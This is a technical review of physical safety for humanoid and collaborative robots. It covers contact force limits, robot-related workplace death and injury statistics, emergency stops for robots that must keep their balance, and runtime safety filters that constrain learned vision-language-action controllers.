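All of these calculations assume blunt contact with an adult's body. Force limits for a body region typically assume a contact area of up to 1 square centimetre, and the permitted force shrinks in proportion to the area. A screwdriver tip that touches a tenth of a square centimetre would reduce the force limit from 280 newtons to 28, and the 15-kilogram robot's speed limit to about 5 centimetres per second. A blade is worse because it cuts by sliding, with very little force, which a compressed-spring model does not describe.

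An arm that is safe with a foam gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver, which is one reason the 2025 standard applies the word "collaborative" to the application rather than the robot. A factory can reassess the arm whenever it changes the tool, but a capable robot changes what it is holding many times an hour, and the VLA may control which way a sharp object points. The designer could limit which objects the robot may carry, or make it slow down when carrying sharp ones, though the second option only works if the robot recognises that an object is sharp.

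The chest has a higher limit for a brief blow than for sustained pressure, but for the skull and face the two limits are the same. This explains only part of the difference between the Panda's limits for the face and the chest, because the face also has a lower pain threshold. In the warehouse, a box carried at waist height would hit a standing worker in the abdomen but could hit a crouching worker in the face.

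The formula's speed limits can't be relied on for children, because the Mainz researchers tested only adults and nothing in their data shows that a child's chest tolerates the same force. If a designer changes only the body mass, from 40 kilograms for an adult to 15 kilograms for a small child, the formula raises the speed limit for the 15-kilogram robot from 0.54 to 0.65 metres per second, because a lighter body is easier to push away. A child's head is also at the height of an adult's chest or stomach.

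A push can injure someone after the robot has stopped touching them. If the 80-kilogram humanoid walks into the 40-kilogram model body at 1 metre per second, the two are moving together at 0.67 metres per second when the force peaks. A warehouse worker will probably stagger and recover, but the 85-year-old with a walking frame may fall onto a hard floor, and the robot's force limits don't reduce that impact. To avoid knocking people over, robots in homes may therefore have to move more slowly than the pain limits require.

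### Deaths around industrial robots

Most of the evidence on robot deaths comes from fixed machines in factories. In *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) found 41 deaths by searching a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then reading each description to confirm that a robot was involved. The robot was fixed in place in 34 of the 41 cases, and 32 of the 41 descriptions recorded that a robot moving under its own power had made contact with the victim.

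Maintenance was under way in at least 24 of the 41 cases (59 per cent). The descriptions specify the work in 17 of these, and in 12 of those 17 the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. A worker in a hurry might skip the lockout padlock for such routine interruptions.

The figures don't establish that most victims were inside the fence for maintenance. Only ten descriptions mention a robotic cell, cage or curtain, and the study doesn't report how many of those deaths happened during maintenance. The descriptions are short, so the counts of deaths involving barriers and deaths involving maintenance are both minimums. Mentions of maintenance rose from 42 per cent of cases in the first half of the period to 73 per cent in the second, but the descriptions also became more detailed, so maintenance may not have become more dangerous.

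Even the total depends on how deaths are counted. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH figure of 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, which is more deaths in a shorter period. Anandan (2015), in *Robot Safety, Everything But Routine*, written for an industry association, cites 27 deaths in the regulator's incident reports from 1984 to 2013. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* lists five deaths under the keyword "robot" between September 2022 and February 2024. A robot arm crushed one of these workers, but another died of natural causes, so each case needs checking before anyone uses the list as a statistic.

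Whichever count is right, such deaths are rare. Layne found 19 in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while yearly robot installations worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed the same trend, the risk per robot fell considerably. We can't tell from these data whether fences, better training or different work caused the fall. Deaths near fences aren't evidence that fences are dangerous either, since the biggest robots are usually the ones behind them. A fair comparison would need the hours that people spent near fenced and unfenced robots of similar power, which nobody seems to have collected.

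Seven of the 41 deaths involved mobile robots, which are closer to the machines now entering warehouses. In one case that Layne describes, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started up again and crushed the worker. The forklift had no gate around it, so there was no interlock to stop it when the worker approached. A humanoid that freezes in an aisle could cause the same kind of accident. It needs a clearly marked power switch that a worker can lock, and a way to support or lower its body so that it doesn't fall on the person who switches it off.

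Nonfatal injuries are more common and follow a somewhat different pattern. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) identified 77 accidents in US severe injury reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso, while mobile robots mainly caused leg and foot fractures. The study recommends guards and sensors that can detect individual limbs, because a system designed to detect whole people may miss a hand.

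The largest set of injury records comes from Ohio. In *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims, about 85 per cent of which involved no more than a week off work. They found that claims fell by 51 per cent over the two decades and suggest that new safety standards may have helped. That is plausible, but the figure is not adjusted for the number of robots or the hours people worked near them, and the last year of data was the first of the pandemic.

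The Ohio records don't show whether fences work either. The robot was caged in 14 per cent of claims and uncaged in 31 per cent, but the reviewers couldn't tell in the remaining 55 per cent. They classed about three-quarters of the claims as collaborative, but that label covered tasks as varied as assembly and welding, so the figure doesn't measure how well force-limited robots perform. At least a fifth of the injuries came from overexertion, such as lifting parts while loading a machine, which neither a fence nor a softer arm would have done much to prevent.

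### Injury rates where robots are common

Robots can also make work safer by taking over dangerous tasks, but accident counts don't include the injuries this prevents. Economists have instead compared injury rates between places with more and fewer robots. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) uses about 446,000 yearly injury records from US workplaces between 2005 and 2011. The data didn't show which workplaces had robots, so the paper estimates each area's exposure from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots each industry later installed. Companies might buy robots for reasons that also affect injuries, such as a boom in orders. To reduce this problem, the paper relies on the part of US robot adoption that was predictable from adoption in the same industries in nine European countries.

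An additional 1.34 robots per 1,000 workers reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year, or 16 per cent of the average. In manufacturing the reduction was 1.75 per 100, or 28 per cent. Robots actually increased by only 0.37 per 1,000 workers over the period, which implies about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers. Injury trends from 1996 to 2001 showed no sign that the areas that later gained more robots were already getting safer, which makes it more likely that the robots caused the reduction.

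However, the study found no clear effect on injuries serious enough to keep people off work. The estimate is compatible with anything from a 6 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The robots of that period were also mostly industrial machines kept apart from people, so the results support moving heavy work to machines more than removing the fences around robots.

Warehouses showed almost the reverse pattern. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found that robotics was associated with 40 per cent fewer severe injuries and 77 per cent more non-severe ones. The data covered more than 140 Amazon warehouses from 2016 to 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*. Severe injuries were those that made people miss work, such as broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe ones were mostly sprains,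 strains and repetitive-motion problems that often led to lighter duties. Together, these changes would raise total injuries unless about two-thirds or more were severe to begin with.

The split probably arose because the robots changed the workers' jobs. Machines took over the heavy lifting and long walks, which removed many chances of a serious accident, but the remaining work was faster and more repetitive. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon workers, and some in robotic warehouses described picking targets two to three times as high as elsewhere, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Online posts are a poor sample of the workforce, but non-severe injuries rose most around Prime Day and the winter holidays, when the pace is highest, which fits the explanation well.

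Other figures appear to contradict the fall in severe injuries. OnLabor's *Amazon’s approach to robotics is seriously injuring warehouse workers* cites a report that found 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at Amazon's robotic sites in 2019, over 54 per cent more than at its other sites. Tech Brew's *Injury rates were reportedly 50% higher at Amazon’s robotic warehouses* (2020) reported that the news organisation Reveal had found a similar gap of 50 per cent in internal records from more than 150 warehouses. Amazon disputed Reveal's definition of a serious injury and said the recuperation time it grants inflated the numbers.

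Definitions could account for much of the disagreement. If "serious" includes cases that led to lighter duties, the rate can rise while the number of people missing work falls. The sites may also have differed before the robots arrived, for instance in size or how busy they were, and a simple comparison of rates would count those differences as effects of the robots. Burtch and colleagues used triple differences, which compares changes across several groups to remove lasting differences between them. This makes their result more credible, though it can still be misleading if something else changed at the robotic sites at the same time.

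Suppose the humanoid brings boxes to the packing bench twice as fast as a person did. Even if it stays within every force limit and never touches the packer, the packer may injure a wrist over the season from trying to keep up. To prevent this, the warehouse's manager has to set a slower target or change the packer's tasks regularly.

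## Stopping a robot that has to keep its balance

If a robot moves faster than the force limits allow and no fence surrounds it, it has to stop before anyone reaches it. Most machines can stop by cutting their own power. A walking robot needs power to stay upright, so its emergency stop depends on the same motors and balancing software it uses to walk.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the machine brakes under control and loses power once it has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the machine also brakes under control, but the power stays on.

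A category 0 stop suits an arm bolted to the floor. When the current stops, springs clamp brakes onto the joints and the arm stays where it is without energy or computation, so a crashed program or a severed cable can't make it move again.

When a humanoid robot loses power, its centre of mass can drop 0.8 metres in as little as 0.4 seconds. Someone who presses the stop button because a colleague is too close could therefore make the robot fall on that colleague. Brakes on the joints wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot that freezes in mid-stride falls over.

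The robot therefore has to keep balancing while it stops, and how quickly it can do so depends on where it is in its stride. With both feet on the ground it can slow down fast. With one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. A simple model, which treats the robot as a weight on top of a stiff leg, gives the distance ahead of the centre of mass at which that foot must land:

distance = walking speed × √(height of the centre of mass ÷ g)

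Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For the box-carrying humanoid, walking at 1 metre per second with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, the distance is 0.30 metres, and at half that speed it is 0.15 metres. If a pallet is in the way, the robot needs extra steps to stop. Braking harder may not help, because an abrupt halt can make the robot fall.

A humanoid that halts and stays standing doesn't fit the stop categories well. It brakes like a category 1 machine, but a category 1 stop cuts the power once the machine has halted. ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only categories 0 and 1, so a robot that needs power to stay standing does not clearly comply.

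### A certified chain with an uncertified last link

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and two colleagues at Siemens tested how much of a humanoid's emergency stop the existing standards can cover. They had a Unitree G1 carry a one-inch cube between two stations in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. A conveyor closed off most of the cell, and a light curtain monitored the open side.

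When someone breaks the light curtain or presses the emergency stop, a safety controller beside the cell sends a stop command by radio. A program on the robot's computer receives the command and passes it to the balancing software, which brings the robot to a standstill. The robot cannot move again until an operator acknowledges the stop. If the radio link fails, a watchdog, a timer that runs out unless messages keep arriving, triggers the same stop.

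The sensing and the logic use ordinary certified parts. To show how reliable such a chain can be, the study cites Siemens' figures for an emergency stop on a conventional machine. The table gives each part's probability of a dangerous failure per hour (PFHD) and its counterpart in the G1's cell.

| Part of the chain | Conventional machine | PFHD | G1 cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 0.91 in 1 billion | Light curtain and emergency stop button |
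| Logic | Safety controller | 5.00 in 1 billion | Safety controller |
| Reaction | Two switches that cut the power | 1.45 in 1 billion | Radio link, robot's computer and balancing software |
| Total | | 7.35 in 1 billion | Unknown |

The conventional chain reaches PL e, the highest performance level. Across the earlier fleet of 1,000 robots, it would fail dangerously about once in 27 years. These figures don't apply to the G1, even for detection and logic, because the researchers have not yet recalculated them for the parts in its cell.

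The robot's reaction to the stop command is the bigger problem. Nobody knows how often the balancing software fails dangerously, so the PFHD of the whole chain can't be calculated. If the software failed dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the certified parts would add less than 0.01% to the total rate of dangerous failures, and making them more reliable would achieve almost nothing. Ding and colleagues therefore don't claim PL e for the complete system. The G1's computer isn't built to a safety standard either. Replacing it with one that is would let the robot receive the stop command more reliably, but the robot would still depend on the balancing software to carry it out.

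The study also breaks down the time from detection to standstill.

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain detects the person | 11 |
| Safety input registers the signal | 4 to 10 |
| Safety controller processes it | 15 to 40 |
| Radio delivers the command | 30 to 39 (watchdog limit: 192) |
| Robot's computer receives it | 5 to 20 |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 300 to 1,000 |

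In the study, the slowest measured or specified times add up to 1.12 seconds. The first four steps, which established methods can assess, take 0.1 seconds of that. The robot takes nearly all the remaining time to come to a halt.

The researchers tested what happens when the signal disappears by switching off the radio's access point, disconnecting its antenna, unplugging its wired connection and stopping the safety controller. They tried each method three times while the robot was moving. In all 12 trials, the G1 came to a balanced standstill after 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

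This is encouraging, but 12 trials are too few to show that falls are rare. Even if one stop in five ended in a fall, the robot would complete 12 in a row without falling about 7 per cent of the time. The slowest trial also took 1.3 seconds, while the watchdog limit and the longest measured stop add up to 1.19 seconds, so the budget's worst case may be too optimistic.

Much remains untested. The researchers planned 20 to 30 trials for each type of interruption, including people breaking the light curtain while the robot walked or handled the cube, but they don't report how reliably it stopped in those cases. They left false alarms, tolerance of lost radio messages and stopping distances at different speeds for a later study. They argue that stopping with one foot in the air is the hardest case, but give no separate results for it. A one-inch cube also hardly affects a robot's balance, whereas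 a 10-kilogram box held in front of the chest might.

### How far away people have to be

ISO 13855 converts the stopping time into the minimum distance between a light curtain and the hazard behind it:

S = K × T + C

S is the distance and T is the time from detection to standstill. K is the person's approach speed, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. C allows for how far someone can reach through the curtain before it reacts. In millimetres, it is 8 × (d − 14), where d is the width of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

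With T at 1.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 metres before the G1 is still. That value of T includes the measured radio delay of 39 milliseconds, but a command could take up to 192 milliseconds before the watchdog runs out and triggers the automatic stop. Using that limit raises T to about 1.27 seconds. The table adds the allowance for a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, then the distance the robot could cover if it were walking towards the curtain at 0.5 metres per second.

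| What the calculation includes | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Person walking, T = 1.1 s | 1.76 m |
| Person walking, T = 1.27 s | 2.03 m |
| The same, plus reach through the curtain | 2.16 m |
| The same, plus the robot's own approach | 2.80 m |

Even the smallest of these distances exceeds the cell's 1.5-metre width. If the curtain stands at the edge of a long open side, someone walking in could reach the robot anywhere in the cell before it stopped. If the open side is a short one, the distance in the last row leaves the robot only 20 centimetres of the cell's 3-metre length.

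The curtain therefore has to stand well outside the cell. Along one of the cell's long sides, an empty strip 2.03 metres deep would take up 6.1 square metres of floor, compared with 4.5 for the cell itself. Ding and colleagues use the formula to justify setting the curtain back, and they restrict where and how fast the robot walks, but they don't calculate S.

Cutting the longest stop from 1 second to half a second would shorten the distance by 0.80 metres, while removing the radio delay altogether would shorten it by 0.31 metres at most. The difficulty is stopping the robot sooner without making it fall. Walking more slowly is probably the safest way to do this, because the robot then has less momentum to lose and doesn't have to place its foot as far ahead.

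The box-carrying humanoid has no curtain and must detect people with its own sensors. Suppose it also needs 1.27 seconds to stop. A worker walking towards it covers 2.03 metres in that time, and the robot could cover up to 1.27 metres at its normal speed, so it has to detect the worker from about 3.3 metres away. It can't do that if the worker steps out from behind a rack 1 metre ahead. The robot should therefore already be walking slowly enough to meet the force limits when it is near the end of a rack.

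### What Agility changed after its robot fell

Up to its third generation, Agility Robotics' Digit robot had only one safety function, an emergency stop that someone operated remotely, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. The stop relied on a person noticing the danger and pressing the button in time.

Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if communication failed. Stopping when the signal is lost is sound practice for ordinary machines. Here, however, a fault in the radio link could make an otherwise working robot fall.

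The next version put the safety controller on board and gave Digit a category 1 stop, so the robot could come to a controlled halt even if communication failed. The motors keep their power until Digit can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Customers' staff also received a control pendant to intervene.

The new controller provides safety functions at PL d, according to The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025). A buyer should ask exactly what that grade covers, because a controller can command a stop very reliably while the software that carries it out has no grade, as in the Siemens cell. Agility judged the changes insufficient to protect people nearby and kept Digit behind barriers.

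The company had a strong commercial reason to remove the enclosures. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, complained that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs "a 10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls", according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If Diez meant feet, 150 enclosures would take up about 2,800 square metres.

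Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to work without the walls. It uses cameras and AI to watch for people, and avoids them, stops or sits down when it detects them. Whether AI can be trusted to detect people as a safety function is a separate question, but sitting down makes good sense. Once the robot is resting securely on the floor, it no longer has to balance and can lose power without toppling.

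Sitting down also has drawbacks. The robot needs time to get down, and a worker can walk 1.6 metres towards it each second. It must also lower whatever it is holding, which for Digit 5 can weigh 50 pounds (23 kilograms). Once it is down, someone could trip over it if it is sitting in an aisle.

Agility says Digit 5 offers "cooperative safety", which it defines as working in the same space as people, at a safe distance and without barriers. Diez described it more loosely to Bloomberg as working in close proximity to people. In a comment on The Robot Report's article, Robert Little distinguished cooperative robots, which share a room with people but stay away from them, from collaborative robots, which work alongside them. By Agility's definition, Digit 5 is cooperative, so a buyer who wants a robot to hand boxes to a packer at arm's length would need a collaborative one.

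Agility has shown less in public than it has announced. Its earlier robots have worked for customers, but behind barriers, so that experience is little evidence of how Digit behaves when someone walks up to it. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. *Le Digit 5 d'Agility gagne de nouvelles jambes, batteries et améliorations* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) reports Agility's claim that when it suddenly removed the floor from under the robot, Digit 5 took a corrective step and kept hold of its load. Both demonstrations suggest that the functions exist. To judge their reliability, a buyer would need to know how long Digit 5 takes to stop or sit, how many times it has fallen while doing so, and the distance at which it detects people.

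Other parts of the plan are not yet in place. Le Fil Robotique reports that early access is planned for the first half of 2027 and general sale for the end of that year. Digit 5 still lacks the CE marking it needs for sale in the EU, though this is a goal. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that Agility is also adding a stop pendant from FORT Robotics and sensors beyond the robot. Sensors on the racks could detect a worker before Digit comes round the corner, which would help with the distances calculated above. But if they send their warnings by radio, Digit again needs a safe response if it loses the signal.

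The company had already said of cooperative safety, in an interview for McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, that "we have solved it". That seems premature. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* reports that the ISO group writing the standard for balancing robots began work in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, so the standard is due around mid-2028. Digit 5 would go on general sale before then, and its first buyers would have to judge the evidence for its safety without that standard.

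Some buyers could avoid the problem by choosing a robot with a wheeled base that is stable when stationary, because it doesn't fall over when it loses power. Under ISO 12100, designers should remove a hazard before they guard against it, so they should have a good reason for choosing legs for a robot that will work on a flat warehouse floor.

### Predicting whether a stop will work

A robot that can't stop safely from every position could monitor itself and stop while it can still do so safely. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a neural network to do this on a G1 that picked an object off a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. Three of the four Siemens researchers also took part in this study.

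The robot has one fixed emergency routine, which brings it to a standing posture with both feet on the ground and its arms in a set position. The network uses the robot's state, such as its posture and movement, to estimate the probability that the routine would succeed. Success means reaching the final posture within a time limit without falling, hitting anything or forcing a joint past its limit. If the probability drops too low, the monitor starts the routine without anyone having to press a button.

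The researchers couldn't make a real robot fall thousands of times to train the network, so they recorded the robot's states during normal work and loaded them into a simulator. There they triggered the emergency routine from each state and noted the result. Most states were easy cases that added little to the training, so each new round sampled more heavily from those the network had got wrong. In tests entirely in simulation, the network identified 88 per cent of unsafe states after training on 7,339 examples. With even sampling, it needed 12,564 examples to reach 89 per cent.

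On five new runs of the real robot, the monitor missed 5.9 per cent of the unsafe states and raised a false alarm in 30.0 per cent of the safe ones. The correct answers again came from simulated stops, so these figures measure how well the network predicts the simulator's results from a real robot's states. They are also weak evidence about falls, because in most of the unsafe cases the robot's feet were still and its upper body hit something during the stop, presumably because the emergency routine moves the arms without taking the surroundings into account.

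A more cautious setting on the monitor catches more dangerous states but interrupts more work. In simulation, the most cautious setting caught 99.4 per cent of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 38 per cent of safe ones. A warehouse manager whose robot kept stopping for no visible reason would be tempted to switch the monitor off.

Floor friction also affects how well the monitor works. When the researchers raised the simulator's friction beyond the range used in training, the share of unsafe states the monitor caught fell from 88.8 to 74.7 per cent. Feet that would normally slip a little gripped instead, and the robot tipped over them. A monitor trained for polished concrete might therefore miss many unsafe states on a rubber mat.

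Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99 per cent satisfies SIL 2, a reliability grade from a parallel set of standards that roughly corresponds to PL d. That doesn't follow, because SIL 2 allows up to one failure in 100 uses only for a safety function that people need no more than once a year. For functions in more frequent use, the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot entered an unsafe state once an hour and the monitor missed 0.6 per cent of these states, it would miss one about every 160 hours. Most of those misses would do no harm, because nobody would need the robot to stop at that moment, but certification would require evidence of how often someone would need it to.

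The later Siemens paper is more cautious and describes the monitor's output as "a probabilistic confidence rather than a certifiable guarantee". PFHD is also a probability, but it is based on different evidence. Engineers calculate the PFHD of two power switches from records of how such switches wear out, and they include the second switch in case the first one sticks. The monitor's accuracy figure comes from one task in one simulated setting, and adding a second copy of the network wouldn't help because it would make the same mistakes. To certify the monitor, its makers would at least need to define the floors, loads and tasks it covers, test it against physical stops and run it on a safety-rated computer.

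The monitor can help a designer long before that. It showed the highest risk while the G1 was picking up or putting down its object, and low risk during steady walking. The designer could change the emergency routine so that the robot draws its arms clear of the conveyor before raising them, or leave more room around the cart. Either change would make some unsafe states safe, whether or not the monitor is running.

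## Keeping a learned controller within safe limits

An emergency stop protects people once something has gone wrong. It would be better if the VLA never sent a dangerous command, but nobody can prove in advance that it won't. In conventional control software, an engineer can find the line that halts the robot when a person comes near and check what it does if a sensor reading is missing. A VLA has no such line because its behaviour comes from a huge set of numbers adjusted in training, and an engineer can't tell from reading them what the robot will do in an unfamiliar aisle.

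Engineers also can't test a learned controller on every possible input. Even a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, each either black or white, has about 10¹²⁰ possible patterns, and a robot's cameras take much larger pictures in colour. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, treats complete verification of realistic learned systems as infeasible and proposes an extra layer that enforces safety while the machine runs.

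### A simple layer that can overrule a complex one

In the Simplex architecture, a complex, unverified controller runs the machine as long as a simple backup controller could still bring it to safety. A monitor checks this continually and switches to the backup before safe recovery becomes impossible. Engineers call this general approach runtime assurance.

Fighter jets already use this kind of backup. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. It did this without identifying why the pilot had stopped flying, and a robot's backup can likewise step in without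 identifying why the VLA has made a mistake.

This makes the safety case much smaller. Engineers have to verify the monitor and the backup, but they don't have to repeat that work each time the complex controller changes. That saves a lot of work for a fleet whose VLA is updated regularly. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists a similar arrangement as one route to certification: a simple system with the required reliability grade checks the AI's dangerous decisions and blocks them.

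The backup is difficult for a humanoid because the robot has to come to a balanced standstill, using software whose failure rate is unknown, whereas a jet can pull up. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance proof that the backup is safe. In one case study, F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. For a humanoid, such a check would have to predict whether a stop from the current posture will succeed, and the G1's stop monitor so far does this only roughly.

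### How a safety filter limits speed

Switching to a backup is abrupt. A safety filter instead makes the smallest change to each command that keeps the robot safe. It starts from a safety margin, h:

h = distance to the person − minimum distance

The filter then requires that h never shrink faster than a set multiple of h:

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

If the robot always has some command that meets this condition, h is a control barrier function. The number α sets how quickly the robot may use up its margin.

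With a minimum distance of 0.5 metres and an α of 1 per second, a robot 1.5 metres from someone standing still has an h of 1.0 metre, so it may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second. At 0.7 metres, h is 0.2 metres and the limit is 0.2 metres per second. At 0.5 metres, the robot may not come any closer. A robot that always moved at the limit would lose 63 per cent of its remaining margin every second and never quite reach the minimum distance.

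The filter restricts only movement towards the person. Suppose the VLA commands a speed of 1 metre per second at 45 degrees to the direction of someone 0.7 metres away. Without the filter, the robot would approach at 0.71 metres per second and move sideways at the same speed. The filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 metres per second and leaves the sideways movement unchanged, so the robot steps around the person.

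With a larger α, the robot can keep its speed for longer but then has to brake harder. A robot moving at the limit decelerates at α times its speed, so at 1 metre per second an α of 3 requires braking at 3 metres per second squared. A humanoid that takes a second to stop from that speed brakes at only about 1 metre per second squared, so its legs couldn't brake hard enough for an α of 3.

People also move, and their approach uses up the same margin. The table shows what the filter permits, still with an α of 1.

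| Distance | Margin h | Person standing still | Person approaching at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 m | Approach at up to 2.5 m/s | Approach at up to 1.0 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m | Approach at up to 1.0 m/s | Back away at 0.5 m/s or more |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 m | Approach at up to 0.2 m/s | Back away at 1.3 m/s or more |

If there is a rack behind the robot, it can't back away, and no command meets the condition. The designer has to decide beforehand what the robot should do then. Standing still is usually the best choice, because a robot that backs into a rack may fall over.

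### Filters on an arm and a humanoid

In *VLPSA*, Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) put a filter of this kind between a VLA and a robot arm. Depth sensors map which parts of the workspace are occupied. The filter uses this map to compute a function h that is zero at the surface of every obstacle and positive in free space. It checks h at hundreds of points on the arm and on whatever the gripper is holding. On the real arm, the VLA planned ten times a second and the filter corrected the movement 150 times a second.

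In 1,600 simulated runs among obstacles, the vision-language-action model (VLA) alone avoided collisions 23.1 per cent of the time. With the safety filter, it avoided them 91.2 per cent of the time and completed slightly more tasks (55.5 per cent, up from 49.1). When the filter ignored the object in the gripper, avoidance fell to 76.7 per cent. The same omission could cause collisions when a humanoid carries a large box in front of its chest.

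In the tests that varied which object the arm had to pick up, the filter reduced the success rate from 49.5 to 39.0 per cent. Some attempts failed because the VLA, pushed off its path, reached for something the filter blocked it from touching. Even so, the share of these runs that succeeded without a collision nearly doubled, from 20.8 to 38.2 per cent.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, tested a filter on a real Unitree G1, this time with a person as the unverified controller. An operator in a virtual-reality headset used the robot's arm to work one of two neighbouring switches, with the power off, and then deliberately pushed the tool towards the other. The filter had to keep the tool 5 centimetres away from a virtual box around the wrong switch.

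In 12 attempts, the tool never touched the wrong switch, and the operator completed the task in 10 of them. The operator blamed the arm's limited reach for the two failures. The study included no real-world attempts without the filter, so it doesn't show how often the tool would otherwise have touched the wrong switch.

In one attempt, the tool moved past the edge of the virtual box, where the filter's geometry no longer worked, and the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator ordered it back. Freezing does little harm when the robot is standing beside a dead switch, but a filter on a walking humanoid can't simply freeze the legs.

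### Looking ahead with reachability

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could prevent the crash. Reachability analysis finds such states by working out whether any sequence of commands would still avoid the collision.

A humanoid walking straight at a person at speed v, with maximum braking a, needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, that is 0.5 metres. To stay at least 0.5 metres from the person, it must therefore start braking by the time it is 1 metre away. If it waits until 0.9 metres, it is still 40 centimetres outside that limit but can no longer stop before crossing it.

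For more complicated movements, a computer works backwards from the collisions. It gives each state a value, which is the smaller of the current safety margin and the best value that any command can reach in the next step. If the value is zero or less, the robot can no longer avoid a breach. The calculation soon becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. With ten grid points per dimension, position and speed along a line need 100 grid cells. The G1 has 29 joints, each with a position and a speed, so it would need 10⁵⁸ cells.

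Li (2026), in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, avoided this by filtering only three commands (forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate) and leaving joint control to the G1's own walking software. A neural network learned to estimate the value of each command from the robot's sensors, first in simulation and then from 157 recorded runs of the real robot. When the estimate for the planned command fell too low, a second network chose a safer one.

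Li then placed a bin in the path of the real robot in ten layouts. The table shows the results when the filter used the camera, the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with a laser) or both.

| Sensors used by the filter | Reached the goal without a collision | Hit the bin |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Camera | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Lidar | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Lidar and camera | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

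The filters clearly helped, since the unfiltered robot hit the bin every time. The choice of sensor probably also matters. Before the training on real recordings, the robot hit the bin in eight of ten runs with the camera alone and in two with both sensors. But in the final test, the results for lidar alone and for both sensors differ by a single run, which is too little to choose between them.

One collision in ten is also far too many for a safety function, especially when the obstacle is a stationary bin. Li trained the filter to keep the robot 1 metre from obstacles, yet with both sensors the robot's closest approach averaged 0.68 metres. A more serious weakness is that the filter relies on a neural network's estimate of the reachability analysis, which lacks the guarantee of an exact calculation. This makes the filter as hard to verify as the controller it is meant to restrain. It may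 still prevent many collisions, but a designer can't use it as the simple trusted layer.

### Where the guarantee ends

A filter's guarantee applies to a model of the robot and its surroundings. Suppose the camera overestimates the distance to a person by 0.3 metres. When the person is 0.7 metres away, the filter uses a distance of 1.0 metres and allows a speed of 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.2. It would let the robot come to within 0.2 metres of the person while recording a gap of 0.5 metres.

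A filter can't keep a margin around something the sensors never detect. In principle, a complete filter of the kind Wilkinson and colleagues built should allow no collisions, but 8.8 per cent of the simulated runs had a collision. They attribute the collisions to obstacles that the sensors never saw, objects that slipped in the gripper, and a quirk of the simulator. They also warn that the map lags behind a fast-moving obstacle, and that the arm may be too slow to avoid one.

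The robot may also not move exactly as commanded. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the commanded position of the tool stayed at least 50 millimetres from the box, but the arm lagged slightly behind its commands and came within 49.04 millimetres. A difference of about a millimetre hardly matters with a 50-millimetre margin. But a walking humanoid that has to finish its step before it can stop could overshoot by 30 centimetres, and the designer would have to add that to the minimum distance.

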